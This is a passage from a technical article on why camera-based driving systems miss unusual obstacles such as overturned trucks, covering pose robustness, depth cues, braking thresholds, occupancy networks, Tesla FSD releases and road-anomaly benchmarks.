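Other networks made many of the same mistakes. Alcorn and colleagues tested two other ImageNet classifiers on images that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence, and they failed on 99.9% and 99.4% of them. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset, failed on 75.5%.

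Extra training helped mainly with the objects it included. Retraining one classifier on difficult poses cut its error rate from 99.67% to 6.7% for the objects used in training, but the rate was still 89.2% for seven other objects from the same classes. Adding images of one overturned lorry may therefore do little to help a system recognise another, although the training set had only 30 objects and a more varied one might generalise better.

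The experiment tested correct naming, which is a stricter standard than driving requires. A system that labels an overturned truck as a bus can still brake for it. Errors are dangerous when the system classifies the truck as background or as something the car can safely pass.

### Newer models on the same test

Later networks do better, but unusual poses still cause errors. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) tested 38 newer networks on artificial images and found that unusual poses reduced their accuracy by 14.5% to 45.5%. With real photographs of objects in various poses, the average gap was only 5.2%. Ordinary photographs probably contain fewer extreme rotations.

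*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on the same images of 51 objects, upright and rotated, without any background. For each image, they chose between two names, so guessing would score 50%. The models included vision-language models, which learn from both text and images and can answer questions about a picture.

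| Who or what answered | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, image shown for 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |

Another network had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated images, which made the test harder for networks. On the remaining rotated images, the five vision networks averaged 80%. Gemini's result shows that a trained model can match people on this task. But Gemini answered through an online service with no deadline, while a car at motorway speed has only a few seconds to react. People also needed time, averaging 2.0 seconds when there was no time limit.

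The same study cites earlier work in which networks did worst when objects were 90° from their normal pose. Training on rotated photographs helped networks recognize objects rotated in the plane of the picture, but helped much less when the rotation exposed another side of the object. From behind, a truck lying on its side along the lane looks like an ordinary rear view turned by 90°, so this training should help networks recognize it. The roof of the truck in Taiwan faced the approaching car, and rotating an ordinary picture of a truck's rear or side would not produce that view.

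Other vision-language models have made similar errors. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the angle, position and size of objects within limits meant to keep them recognisable to people. The accuracy of three versions of OpenCLIP fell from 94–98% to about 62%, and GPT-4o's accuracy in answering questions about images fell from 75.4% to 56.3%. The researchers also searched for especially difficult poses and recreated some with real traffic and household objects, which reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy from 100% to 51.3%.

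The choice of model also matters. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that DINOv3 and CLIP handled unfamiliar viewpoints better than SigLIP2 and TIPS when marking out household objects in images.

Vision-language models appear to detect a rotation more easily than they judge its size. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source models could tell whether an object had rotated in 84.2% of cases on average. When asked whether the rotation reached 90°, they scored 37.1%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people scored 93.3%. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) tested 24 models and also found systematic failures in judging orientation. A car can stop for a truck without knowing its exact angle, but orientation would help it predict what happens next, since a truck on its side will not drive away.

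### Which image cues set the distance

Finding an obstacle is only useful if the software also places it at roughly the right distance. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) examines how one network, MonoDepth, estimates distance. MonoDepth had learned from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, and could have used either an object's apparent size or how high in the image the object meets the road.

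The researchers pasted cars into road scenes and varied their vertical position and apparent size separately. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, the network's distance estimate increased almost as it should. Shrinking the car while keeping its point of contact with the road in place did not change the estimate. The network was using vertical position, not apparent size, to estimate distance.

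This could help with an overturned truck, because the network's estimate does not depend on the truck's real size. But it does depend on locating the horizon accurately, and MonoDepth corrected for only 60–70% of changes in camera pitch. In the earlier flat-road example, correcting 60% of a 0.1° tilt would still put the trailer at about 140 m or 162 m, depending on the direction of the tilt, instead of 150 m.

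The network also needs to find the bottom edge of the object. A fridge and a dog pasted into the scene did not appear reliably in the depth map, which showed flat road where they stood. Adding a dark shadow underneath made both appear, although the fridge appeared only up to the line between its two doors. A car with its centre removed still appeared almost complete, because its bottom and side edges remained. Unfamiliar triangles also appeared in the depth map, so objects did not have to belong to a known class.

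An upright truck usually has a dark gap and shadow between its wheels. A truck on its side may rest directly on the road, and its bottom edge could be faint if a pale roof lies against pale concrete. If a network like MonoDepth missed that edge, its depth map might show clear road where the truck lay. An upright trailer crossing the road creates a different risk because much of its lower edge is above the ground. With a camera 1.4 m above the road, a network that mistook an edge 1.1 m up for the point where the trailer meets the road would place that edge at 4.7 times its actual distance.

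Van Dijk and de Croon did not know whether other networks had learned the same cues, but their experiment shows that good average accuracy on normal traffic can depend on a shortcut that fails for unusual objects. Neither this study nor the pose experiments tested Tesla's software.

### Recognising a hazard without braking for it

A system may recognise an obstacle and still not respond to it. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, in the path of the car carrying the cameras. A standard object detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images. The study then ran six end-to-end driving models on the scenes and compared each model's planned path with and without the obstacle.

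The cars were travelling at 5–40 km/h, and the obstacle stood where the car would be in half a second to two seconds. Most of the models hardly reacted, and four of the six slowed by less than 2 km/h on average before hitting the obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, but 62% of its planned paths were still unsafe. Excluding cases where hard braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed the results.

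Two of the models generate written reasoning before choosing a path. This reasoning often included the inserted pedestrians, but the models mostly failed to act on them. In one set of scenes, one model described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and the other in only 24%. The researchers suggest this may be because the vehicle ahead is usually moving in the training data.

One explanation is that recorded human driving contains few examples of emergency braking for an obstacle. After Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained one of the models on edited scenes, it braked much more effectively, including for new objects and in unedited scenes. These were research models handling familiar objects at low speed, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for cars on sale. They suggest that better recognition would not be enough without examples of how to respond.

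### Why rare obstacles raise the braking threshold

Even when a system is trained to brake for obstacles, its designers must choose how much evidence should trigger braking. Suppose a real obstacle appears once every 50,000 km, and the car passes a harmless lookalike, such as a shadow or a plastic bag, every kilometre. If the system mistakes 0.1% of the lookalikes for obstacles, it will brake falsely 50 times for each real obstacle. For someone who drives 20,000 km a year, that means 20 false brakings a year.

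To get one false braking per real obstacle, the error rate for lookalikes would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.002%. Designers can lower the error rate by requiring a higher confidence score before the system brakes, but real obstacles then have to reach that score too. Unfamiliar obstacles tend to score lowest, so the system will miss them first.

The best threshold depends on the cost of each error. If *p* is the probability that the obstacle is real, braking is worthwhile when:

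*p* × cost of a missed obstacle > (1 − *p*) × cost of false braking

If missing an obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as braking falsely, the car should brake whenever *p*, the probability of an obstacle, is above about 0.1%. It would then be reasonable to accept 50 false brakings to avoid one crash. But a driver assistance system has a human to catch its misses, so its maker has a reason to set a higher threshold than it could for a robotaxi.

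According to *Semantic-Drive* (2025), conventional perception software often filters out static objects that do not belong on the road, treating them as background noise to reduce false alarms. The paper gives the example of a large dumpster blocking the road, which such filtering can remove. Conventional radar systems similarly discount stationary echoes.

Tracking objects over several frames can reduce both missed obstacles and false braking. Suppose the car brakes only if it detects an obstacle in at least three of five frames. If it detects a familiar obstacle in 90% of individual frames and errors in different frames are independent, it will brake for that obstacle 99% of the time. If it mistakes a lookalike for an obstacle in 0.1% of frames, it will brake falsely only once for every 2,000 real obstacles. At 30 frames per second, five frames take about a sixth of a second, during which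 a car at 110 km/h travels about 5 m.

Requiring a detection in at least three of five frames also makes the system more likely to miss unfamiliar obstacles. If the detector finds an overturned truck in only 30% of frames, the truck will pass this test 16% of the time. Errors in successive frames are also rarely independent, because a confusing shadow looks much the same a thirtieth of a second later. If one in ten false alarms persists through all five frames, the car still brakes falsely five times for each real obstacle.

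Checking a detection before accepting it can work well for ordinary vehicles. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) describes a bicycle-mounted camera system that required each vehicle to pass three geometric checks as it approached and overtook. The system detected 308 of 315 overtaking vehicles with no false alarms. It missed four because another vehicle blocked the view and left too little tracking history, and three because the detector found them only intermittently or too late.

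Tracking can bridge short gaps in detection, but only for an object the system has already found. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash.

Requiring cameras to agree has similar limits. If two cameras each mistake 0.1% of lookalikes for obstacles and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree leaves one false braking for every 20 real obstacles. But if each detects a real obstacle 90% of the time, both will detect it only 81% of the time. Agreement helps when a dirty lens or a reflection affects one camera. It helps much less when both cameras capture an overturned truck clearly, because their software has usually been trained on similar examples. Alcorn and colleagues found that networks trained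 on the same photographs shared nearly all of the confident errors they tested. Radar and lidar can provide more independent evidence because their errors have different physical causes. Another approach is to train the software to detect occupied space without first identifying what fills it, as occupancy networks do.

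## Detecting occupied space without naming the object

An occupancy network divides the space around a car into small cells and predicts which are filled. It is the main camera-only answer to fixed class lists. Filled cells in the lane ahead are a reason to brake, whether they contain a mattress or the roof of an overturned truck.

### From camera images to a grid

Occ3D, a common research benchmark, uses a grid that reaches 40 m from the car in each direction and is 6.4 m tall. Its cells, known as voxels, are cubes 40 cm across, so the grid has 640,000 of them.

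An image network first converts each camera's picture into features, which are numbers that describe the edges, textures and context around each point. The software must then place these features in the grid, although a pixel gives only the direction of what it shows, not its distance. *Height-Guided Projection Reparameterization for Camera-LiDAR Occupancy* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines two common ways of doing this.

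In the first method, the network estimates a probability for each of many possible distances and spreads the pixel's features along its line of sight in those proportions. If it gives 30 m a probability of 70% and 34 m a probability of 30%, most of the features go to the cells at 30 m. In the second method, the software takes points at several heights in each column of grid cells, calculates where they would appear in the camera images and collects the features there. These points normally reach the top of the grid, so in a column containing a car 1.8 m tall, many of them are above the roof and land on the sky or trees behind it. The column then picks up features that don't belong to the car.

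The network then shifts the earlier grids to account for the car's movement and combines them with the new one. At 110 km/h and 36 images per second, the car moves 85 cm between images, or about two cells. Combining grids can keep an obstacle on the map while a passing car briefly hides it.

Finally, the network predicts what each cell contains. Occ3D has 17 classes and an "empty" label. One class, "others", is for objects that fit none of the rest. A planner that only needs to find free space can ignore the class names and treat everything except empty cells and road surface as an obstacle.

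Training requires a correct answer for each cell. Researchers usually get these answers from lidar, by combining scans from a whole drive and marking the cells that contain points as filled. Only the cars that collect training data need lidar, so the cars sold to customers can run the trained network with cameras alone. A carmaker can also reconstruct the scene from recorded video, because later images show the same obstacle from much closer. Both methods can only label obstacles that a car has already recorded.

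### Tesla's occupancy network in 2022

Tesla was sending an occupancy network to customers' cars by August 2022, according to the company's release notes for that month's update, transcribed in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes [LIST]* (2022). The update switched the network from single images to video, which Tesla said made it robust to temporary occlusions. The network also predicted a velocity for every voxel so that the car could respond to slow-moving objects of any shape, which Tesla called "slow-moving UFOs".

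Tesla presented the grid as a way to handle shapes that a box describes badly. For example, a box around a pickup with a ladder sticking out of the back either leaves out the ladder or covers empty road. But Tesla also kept training its software on named objects. The same update increased the share of real animals that the software detects by 34%, after Tesla doubled the automatically labelled training set. Tesla also made the occupancy network's dataset 2.4 times larger and added difficult examples, but gave no error rate for the network. The notes cover FSD, so Autopilot may not have used the same network.

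### Accuracy with different sensors

Researchers score each class by dividing the number of cells the network labels correctly by the number that belong to the class in either the prediction or the correct answer. The average over all classes is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. Small position errors can lower this score sharply. If a network finds a truck six cells deep but places it two cells (80 cm) too far away, four cells overlap out of eight and the score is 50%, although the error would hardly affect braking.

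The table shows scores compiled by Wu and colleagues on Occ3D, which builds on the nuScenes driving recordings. The last column shows their own network, HiPR. STCOcc had the highest mIoU of the camera-only networks they compared.

| Score, % | Cameras (STCOcc) | Cameras and radar (HyDRa) | Cameras and lidar (HiPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all classes (mIoU) | 45.0 | 44.4 | 54.7 |
| Car | 56.5 | 56.3 | 64.9 |
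| Truck | 44.9 | 44.1 | 55.3 |
| Barrier | 52.3 | 51.1 | 59.7 |
| Traffic cone | 33.8 | 33.7 | 46.2 |
| Others | 15.2 | 15.1 | 16.4 |

These networks differ in more than their sensors, so for a fairer comparison, Wu and colleagues added their lidar method to two existing camera-only networks. The average rose by 10.0 and 11.1 points. *Semantic Occupancy Prediction with Dual Range-Voxel Representation* (2026), which uses lidar alone, also reports that camera methods do worse than lidar methods, and attributes this to ambiguous depth. Lidar is weaker at long range, where its points thin out and, according to *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026), similar classes become harder to tell apart.

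HyDRa does no better with radar than STCOcc does without it. One likely reason is that the nuScenes cars carried conventional radars, which do not measure height. *4DRC-OCC* (2026) combined a single camera with an imaging radar and found a significant improvement, particularly in bad weather and poor light.

The "others" class, which matters most for unusual obstacles, scores 6–15% with cameras alone and 11–17% in the networks that add lidar. These scores can understate how often the networks detect that a space is occupied. If a network labels a mattress as a barrier, the score counts those cells as wrong, but the car would still have a reason to brake. The class also mixes objects that have little in common, so a network has no typical appearance to learn.

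A network scored only on whether each cell is filled or empty doesn't have to name the object. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SemanticKITTI, another benchmark, a camera network called VoxDet scored 46.7% for filled space and 17.8% when it also had to name the class. Some of the errors in detecting filled space are in places hidden from the camera, where the network has to guess. Rarity also affects the scores for familiar classes. Trucks fill 0.16% of the cells in SemanticKITTI, and VoxDet scored 5.2% on them, compared with 27.5% on cars.

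### How distance affects the grid

Another measure, RayIoU, traces simulated rays from the car until each hits a filled cell. A prediction is correct if the class is right and the distance is within 1, 2 or 4 m. At a 1 m tolerance, the camera-only network ALOcc-2D scored 37.1% and HiPR, which builds on the same series of networks, scored 45.9%. At 4 m, the scores were 48.2% and 53.4%. The gap shrinks from 8.8 points to 5.2, so part of the camera-only network's disadvantage comes from surfaces that it detects but places at the wrong distance.

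Occ3D extends only to 40 m, which is too short for motorway driving. The car in the earlier example needs 82 m to brake hard to a stop from 110 km/h, and under the same assumptions 40 m is enough only up to about 73 km/h. A second benchmark, SurroundOcc, extends to 50 m. On SurroundOcc, the best camera-only network in Wu and colleagues' comparison scored 20.8%, against 30.4% for HiPR. Both scores are lower than on Occ3D, but SurroundOcc also tests cells that the cameras cannot see, so the drop does not measure the effect of distance.

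The geometry suggests that accuracy should fall quickly beyond these ranges. With the older Tesla camera from the earlier example, a 40 cm cell spans about 14 pixels at 40 m and 4 at 150 m. A distance error of 15% equals 15 cells at 40 m and 56 cells at 150 m. A grid of 40 cm cells reaching 150 m in every direction would also need 9 million cells, although a maker could save computing power by using larger cells far away or extending the grid only forwards.

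Uncertainty about distance can make an obstacle disappear from the grid. Suppose a barricade one cell thick stands in the lane, and the network detects it with 100% probability but can only narrow its position to a stretch of ten cells. If all ten positions are equally likely, each cell has a 10% probability of being occupied. If the grid only marks cells as occupied above 50%, the lane appears empty. A planner could avoid this by adding up the probabilities along the lane, but that would also add up the small errors in empty cells.

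### Unfamiliar objects still cause errors

An occupancy network does not have to identify an object, but it still learns from examples what filled space looks like. Zhang and colleagues show one scene in which a camera network called SGN marked only a few scattered cells as filled for an unfamiliar object, a piece of clothing. Their modified version reconstructed the object much more completely.

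They also measured how well the modified network could flag unfamiliar objects. When they compared one cell from an unfamiliar object with one from an ordinary part of the scene, the unfamiliar cell had the higher anomaly score 64% of the time on one set of scenes with artificial objects, 47% on another, and 62% on a set with real objects. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A car can brake for an object without flagging it as unfamiliar, so this weakness matters mainly for systems designed to slow down when uncertainty is high.

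A change of surroundings can also reduce accuracy. *OccProphet* (2025), a camera-only network that forecasts occupancy, was less accurate on nuScenes when trained on another company's recordings than when trained on nuScenes itself.

Cell size limits what a grid can show. A plank or a chain lying flat shares its 40 cm cell with the road surface, and the correct label for that cell may be "road". Halving the cell width would help but would require eight times as many cells.

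The grid also doesn't record how hard an object is, so an empty cardboard box looks the same in it as a concrete block of the same size. A car that brakes for every filled cell will brake unnecessarily for boxes and drifting plastic bags. If it learns to drive through some of them, it has to recognise objects again, with the same risk of mistaking a dangerous one for something harmless.

Taha and colleagues avoid names differently, by training a detector to label objects as harmful or harmless according to their position. An object is harmful if enough of its base lies in a zone ahead of the car. The zone's length in metres is twice the car's speed in metres per second, plus a fixed minimum. At 110 km/h, the zone would be 61 m long plus the minimum, so the minimum would have to exceed 21 m to cover the 82 m the car needs to stop. The detector, which uses a camera and lidar, found objects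 from classes it had not seen in training, but only in simulation.

### Learning from how people drive

End-to-end driving goes further than an occupancy network because developers do not have to specify any intermediate result, such as an object class or a filled cell. Tesla introduced it for city streets with FSD v12. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024), a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Tesla made the same change for highway driving at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

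In the simplest form of end-to-end training, the network plans a path from a recorded drive, and the training program penalises it for differing from the human driver's path. When a driver steers around a mattress, the steering is the label, so this training could teach a car to avoid objects that nobody thought to list.

Such recordings are rare, however. If a real obstacle appears once every 50,000 km, as in the earlier example, a million ten-second clips recorded at 60 km/h cover about 167,000 km and contain about three obstacles. A network can drive almost perfectly on average without learning anything from those three. It may also learn a shortcut, such as braking when the car ahead brakes, which doesn't help when there is no car between it and the obstacle.

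Tesla has responded with more data, sharper images and additional kinds of training. According to the notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024), FSD v13, released in December 2024, used full-resolution video from the AI4 cameras at 36 images per second, 4.2 times as much data and five times as much training compute. It also improved "reward predictions for collision avoidance". Rewards let a network learn that a collision is bad even if no human driver in the data had to avoid that one.

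Version 14 followed in October 2025, after the long gap described in Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year* (2025). globalchinaev's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.2.1 with major neural network vision encoder upgrade* reports that a later release, v14.2.1, used higher-resolution image features to improve detection of obstacles and emergency vehicles.

### The November 2026 version

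Tesla began releasing FSD v15 on 21 November 2026 to early-access customers whose cars have AI4 hardware. Faisal's *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (2026) reports that a wider release was due in December. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026) reports that in April Elon Musk described v15 as a much larger model designed for completely unsupervised driving. The version customers received still requires supervision.

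Tesla trained v15's image-processing network on millions of internet videos. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company says the new version is better at detecting potholes, small animals and debris, including chains. Internet videos could plausibly help with rare objects, since people tend to post unusual events. But most lack a record of how a driver steered and braked, so they are likely to improve recognition more than the car's response.

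The company also says v15 cuts the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but it has not published the starting rate. In a critical intervention, the driver has to take over to prevent something serious. Faisal cites an Electrek estimate that v15 would need about one every 50,000 miles, which implies about one every 2,000 miles before v15.

Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about how the system handles overturned trucks. If unusual obstacles caused 4% of critical interventions in the previous version, Tesla could have reduced critical interventions 25-fold by eliminating every other cause, without handling unusual obstacles any better. A separate intervention rate for obstacles in the lane would be far more informative.

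### Collecting and creating rare examples

A large fleet can record events that a random sample of clips would almost never contain. A million cars that each drive 20,000 km a year would pass about 400,000 obstacles a year at the earlier rate, or roughly 1,100 a day. The cars cannot upload everything they record, so the maker has to choose which moments to save. A search for objects that the network flags as unusual will miss the ones it fails to detect. Hard braking or a takeover by the driver is a better trigger for those, because it does not depend on the network's detection.

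Tesla uses its fleet in this way. According to the August 2026 notes for FSD v14.3.7, in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), infrequent events from the fleet improved handling of "rare and unusual objects extending, hanging, or leaning into the vehicle path". The update also prompts drivers to select a reason after they take over, which would help Tesla sort the recordings. The notes do not quantify the improvement for rare objects. More data produced a measured 34% gain for animals in 2022, but animals are a named class with many examples.

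Simulation can supply obstacles that the fleet has not encountered and repeat the same scene at different speeds and in different light. Brief training on edited scenes improved braking in the earlier experiment by Theodoridis and colleagues, which suggests that this approach works. However, the network may learn to detect the editing. Taha and colleagues note that the points of an artificial object pasted into a real lidar scan can differ in brightness from the surrounding points, and a model may respond to this difference. They generated whole scenes in a simulator instead, which avoids the mismatch but makes every part of the scene artificial.

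Vision-language models draw on knowledge from outside driving, and in the study by Ollikka and colleagues, Gemini recognised rotated objects far better than ordinary vision networks did. Such a model could search recorded drives for a truck on its side, where a delay of several seconds is harmless. The delay matters in a moving car, which travels 31 m every second at 110 km/h.

The car also has to act on what it recognises, and in the braking experiment it mostly did not. In its August 2026 notes, Tesla lists a future improvement that would extend "reasoning" from choosing where to stop at a destination to all driving behaviour.

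### When empty space is closed

All of these methods still depend on the camera image. If glare erases the edges of a white trailer, the image lacks the information an occupancy network needs to mark the space as occupied or an end-to-end network needs to brake. Better training can help a network detect faint edges, but only if the sensor recorded them.

Barricades are difficult even in a perfect image, because an accurate occupancy grid marks the gaps between them as free. The system has to learn that barricades close the whole lane, including the gaps. End-to-end training is better suited to this than a grid, because the drivers in its training data stay out of closed lanes, and work zones are much more common than overturned trucks. However, work zone layouts vary widely, and a crew can set up a new one in minutes. FSD v13 added routing around road closures, but that helps only if the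 closure is in the navigation data before the car arrives.

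## Results on datasets of unusual road obstacles

Researchers test how well software handles unfamiliar obstacles by training a network on ordinary street scenes and then showing it images of objects absent from its training. They measure how much of each obstacle the network misses and how much of the ordinary scene it wrongly flags as an obstacle.

Most of these tests use segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. The networks are often trained on Cityscapes, which has 2,975 training images of German street scenes and 19 classes. Because the network has to choose one of those classes, it may label a fallen crate as road. Researchers therefore calculate an anomaly score for each pixel and flag those that score above a threshold.

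### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose an image has 1,000,000 pixels and a fallen crate covers 1,000 of them. With a low enough threshold, the software flags 950 of the crate's pixels, a recall of 95%. At the same threshold, it also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 pixels, or 1%. This 1% is the false positive rate at 95% recall, which researchers write as FPR95.

Even with an FPR95 of 1%, only 950 of the 10,940 flagged pixels belong to the crate, so the precision is 8.7%. Average precision (AP) is the mean precision over all levels of recall as the threshold changes. Random scores would give an AP of about 0.1% here, the crate's share of the image.

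Pixel-level scores favour large obstacles. If an overturned truck covers 50,000 pixels and a crate covers 200, a network that finds only the truck has a pixel recall of 99.6%, though it missed one of the two obstacles. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) therefore also scores whole objects. One of its measures is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are.

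### Scoring unfamiliar pixels

The simplest anomaly score is one minus the highest softmax probability. It fails when the network assigns a high probability to the wrong class. In the earlier example, the detector gave an overturned truck's roof a 97.3% probability of being background, so the roof's anomaly score would be only 2.7%.

An energy score uses the size of the raw scores, which softmax discards:

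energy = −ln(sum of exp(score) over all classes)

The roof's raw scores of 1, 0, −1 and 5 give an energy of −5.0. Lowering every score by 10 would leave the softmax probability at 97.3% but raise the energy to 5.0, which indicates a less familiar input. A simpler method, max logit, uses only the highest raw score.

Researchers can also use outlier exposure, in which they insert unusual objects into ordinary scenes and train the network to give those objects high anomaly scores. Li and colleagues date softmax scoring to 2017 and place outlier exposure and energy scoring in the next stage of the field, around 2019–2020.

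Energy scoring does not always work better on road images, even though it is better in theory. On images from Lost and Found, a dataset of cargo lying on German streets, Rai and colleagues measured an AP of 7.3% for softmax, 6.2% for energy and 10.4% for max logit. When set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, energy scoring also flagged 79% of ordinary pixels, compared with 56% for softmax and 36% for max logit.

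### Scores from 2016 to 2026

Lost and Found appeared in 2016. Fishyscapes (2019) reuses some of its images and adds a test called Static, with objects artificially inserted into ordinary street scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has an Anomaly test, with unusual objects anywhere in the picture, and an Obstacle test, with objects on the road ahead. Its organisers keep the correct answers secret.

In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) compare published results on these tests with those of their own network, also called LARAD. For each test, the table shows the oldest method they list and the one with the highest AP.

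| Test | Oldest method listed: AP / FPR95 | Highest AP listed: AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | SML (2021): 36.6% / 14.5% | PixOOD: 93.6% / 0.5% |
| Fishyscapes Static | SML (2021): 48.7% / 16.8% | LARAD: 98.0% / 0.04% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan Anomaly | PEBAL (2022): 49.1% / 40.8% | LARAD: 96.6% / 2.5% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan Obstacle | PEBAL (2022): 5.0% / 12.7% | MultiShiftSeg: 95.3% / 0.07% |

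Much of the improvement came in 2023, with networks that predict whole regions instead of classifying each pixel separately. One of them, RbA, scored 91.8% on the Obstacle test, where PEBAL had scored 5.0% a year earlier. Older scoring methods also do badly on whole objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that softmax confidence and two other early methods had F1 scores below 15 out of 100 on the Anomaly test and below 12 on the Obstacle test.

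A high score on one test does not reliably predict a high score on another. PixOOD has the highest AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, but on the Anomaly test it scores 68.9% and flags 54% of ordinary pixels when set to catch 95% of the unusual ones. LARAD scores higher on Anomaly (96.6%) than on Fishyscapes Lost and Found (77.8%). Mu and colleagues explain that LARAD relies on the surrounding scene, which makes it less sensitive to tiny, isolated obstacles. Scores also depend on the choice of images and training. RbA's AP is 70.8% in their table for Fishyscapes Lost and Found, but 43.0% in the tests by Rai and colleagues, who used a different selection of Lost and Found images.

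Mu and colleagues also argue that most anomaly detectors rely on unusual textures. Such a detector may miss a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the lane, because both look normal at the roadside. To correct this, they moved roadside objects from Cityscapes images onto the road and trained LARAD on more than 6,000 of the resulting pictures. Its AP on RoadAnomaly, a set of photographs from the web, rose from 92.1% to 94.1%. The gain is small, but RoadAnomaly is probably a weak test of the idea, since many of its objects, such as flocks of sheep, look unusual anyway.

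### Following obstacles through video

A detector that finds an obstacle in one video frame may lose it in the next. Rai and colleagues compared 11 existing methods and two of their own on four video datasets. Three of the datasets came from earlier work, and the team built the fourth from 12,480 frames of Chinese driving video, counting cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins on the road as obstacles.

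Their better method, CC-SAM2, adapts a general-purpose video segmentation model. It had the lowest FPR95 on all four datasets, with 6.2% on Lost and Found and 3.9% on the Chinese videos. But obstacles cover only about 0.02% of the pixels in the Chinese videos. At 95% recall, CC-SAM2 would therefore flag about 200 ordinary pixels for each obstacle pixel, and its AP was only 2.1%.

The methods did worse in unfamiliar surroundings. They were trained on images of German streets, and the best FPR95 on a dataset from India was 25.6%. Rai and colleagues found that every method produced many false alarms there, and more at night.

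Each method was also scored on how consistently it labels the same obstacle and background pixels across a series of frames. On Lost and Found, softmax scored 22.8 out of 100 and CC-SAM2 scored 54.2. On the longer Chinese videos, the best score was 8.3. Low consistency is a problem for a car that waits for several detections before braking.

CC-SAM2's AP on a second German dataset fell from 65.3% to 16.9% when it processed eight frames together instead of two. The videos had only about three labelled frames per second, so obstacles moved a long way between them. Rai and colleagues expect extra frames to help more at a higher frame rate.

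These scores exclude the smallest obstacles. On the two German datasets, Rai and colleagues removed any obstacle that covered fewer than 225 pixels, the area of a square 15 pixels wide. With the AI4 camera in the earlier example, a 20 cm box is at least 15 pixels wide only within about 41 m. A car at 110 km/h needs twice that distance to stop, even when braking hard.

### Training with artificial outliers

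Unlike a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, an object detector may produce no box for an unfamiliar object. Many anomaly methods only score the boxes that the detector proposes, so they cannot recover an obstacle that it missed. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* by training detectors to draw boxes around unusual objects.

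ChatGPT proposed objects that would be unusual in a street scene, and an image generator painted them into street photographs, either on empty road or in place of a car or another ordinary object. The generator sometimes painted a new car instead of the requested object, or nothing at all. A second model checked each result, tightened the bounding boxes around successful additions and identified the failures. The training set had 10,702 images with 15,604 artificial outliers, and the detector learned one extra class for all of them.

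The table compares how detectors trained with and without the outliers perform on real photographs. RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly here are versions of the SegmentMeIfYouCan tests that label each object separately.

| Test | Unusual objects | Ordinary training: found / false detections | With artificial outliers: found / false detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 / 144 | 474 / 471 |
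| Lost and Found | 1,928 | 553 / 3,932 | 1,245 / 2,565 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 / 6,772 | 419 / 1,222 |

The artificial outliers raised the share of objects found on RoadObstacle from 25% to 85%. On Lost and Found, the detector found more than twice as many objects with fewer false detections, but it still missed 35% of the objects. On RoadAnomaly, it found slightly fewer objects but made far fewer false detections.

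The detector depended little on having seen the same kinds of object in training. When Ilyas and colleagues removed from the training data the 20 outlier types that also appeared in the tests, its accuracy score fell by at most 1.5 points. Training on a quarter of the outliers still gave most of the improvement.

However, accuracy on ordinary classes dropped by about two points, mainly in rare classes whose real examples the generator had painted over. Trailers lost 3.2 points and trucks 2.2, while cars lost 1.2. A carmaker could probably avoid part of this loss by painting outliers only on empty road.

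### Obstacles labelled as drivable

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of obstacle pixels that networks labelled as drivable surface in the 1,111 Lost and Found test images that contain obstacles. The share was 60.2% for DeepLabV3+ and 69.4% for SegFormer-B0, both standard segmentation networks, and 35.0% for SemMap, the robot's own network.

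All three networks were trained on only 200 Cityscapes images, so these rates are weak evidence of how a system with a large training set would perform. SemMap had an advantage under that restriction because it uses a large pretrained vision model and trains only a small final stage. SemMap's error rose to 56% when it used Cityscapes' usual 19 classes instead of three broad ones.

SemMap estimates its confidence with a second output that reconstructs the image features produced by the pretrained model. A poor reconstruction indicates unfamiliar content. In some images where SemMap wrongly labelled an obstacle as drivable, its confidence there was clearly low, so later software could have rejected the label. The softmax confidence of the two standard networks often stayed high on such errors, and Jenelten and colleagues found no useful threshold at which softmax confidence would flag 95% of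 the obstacles.

### Barricades and cones

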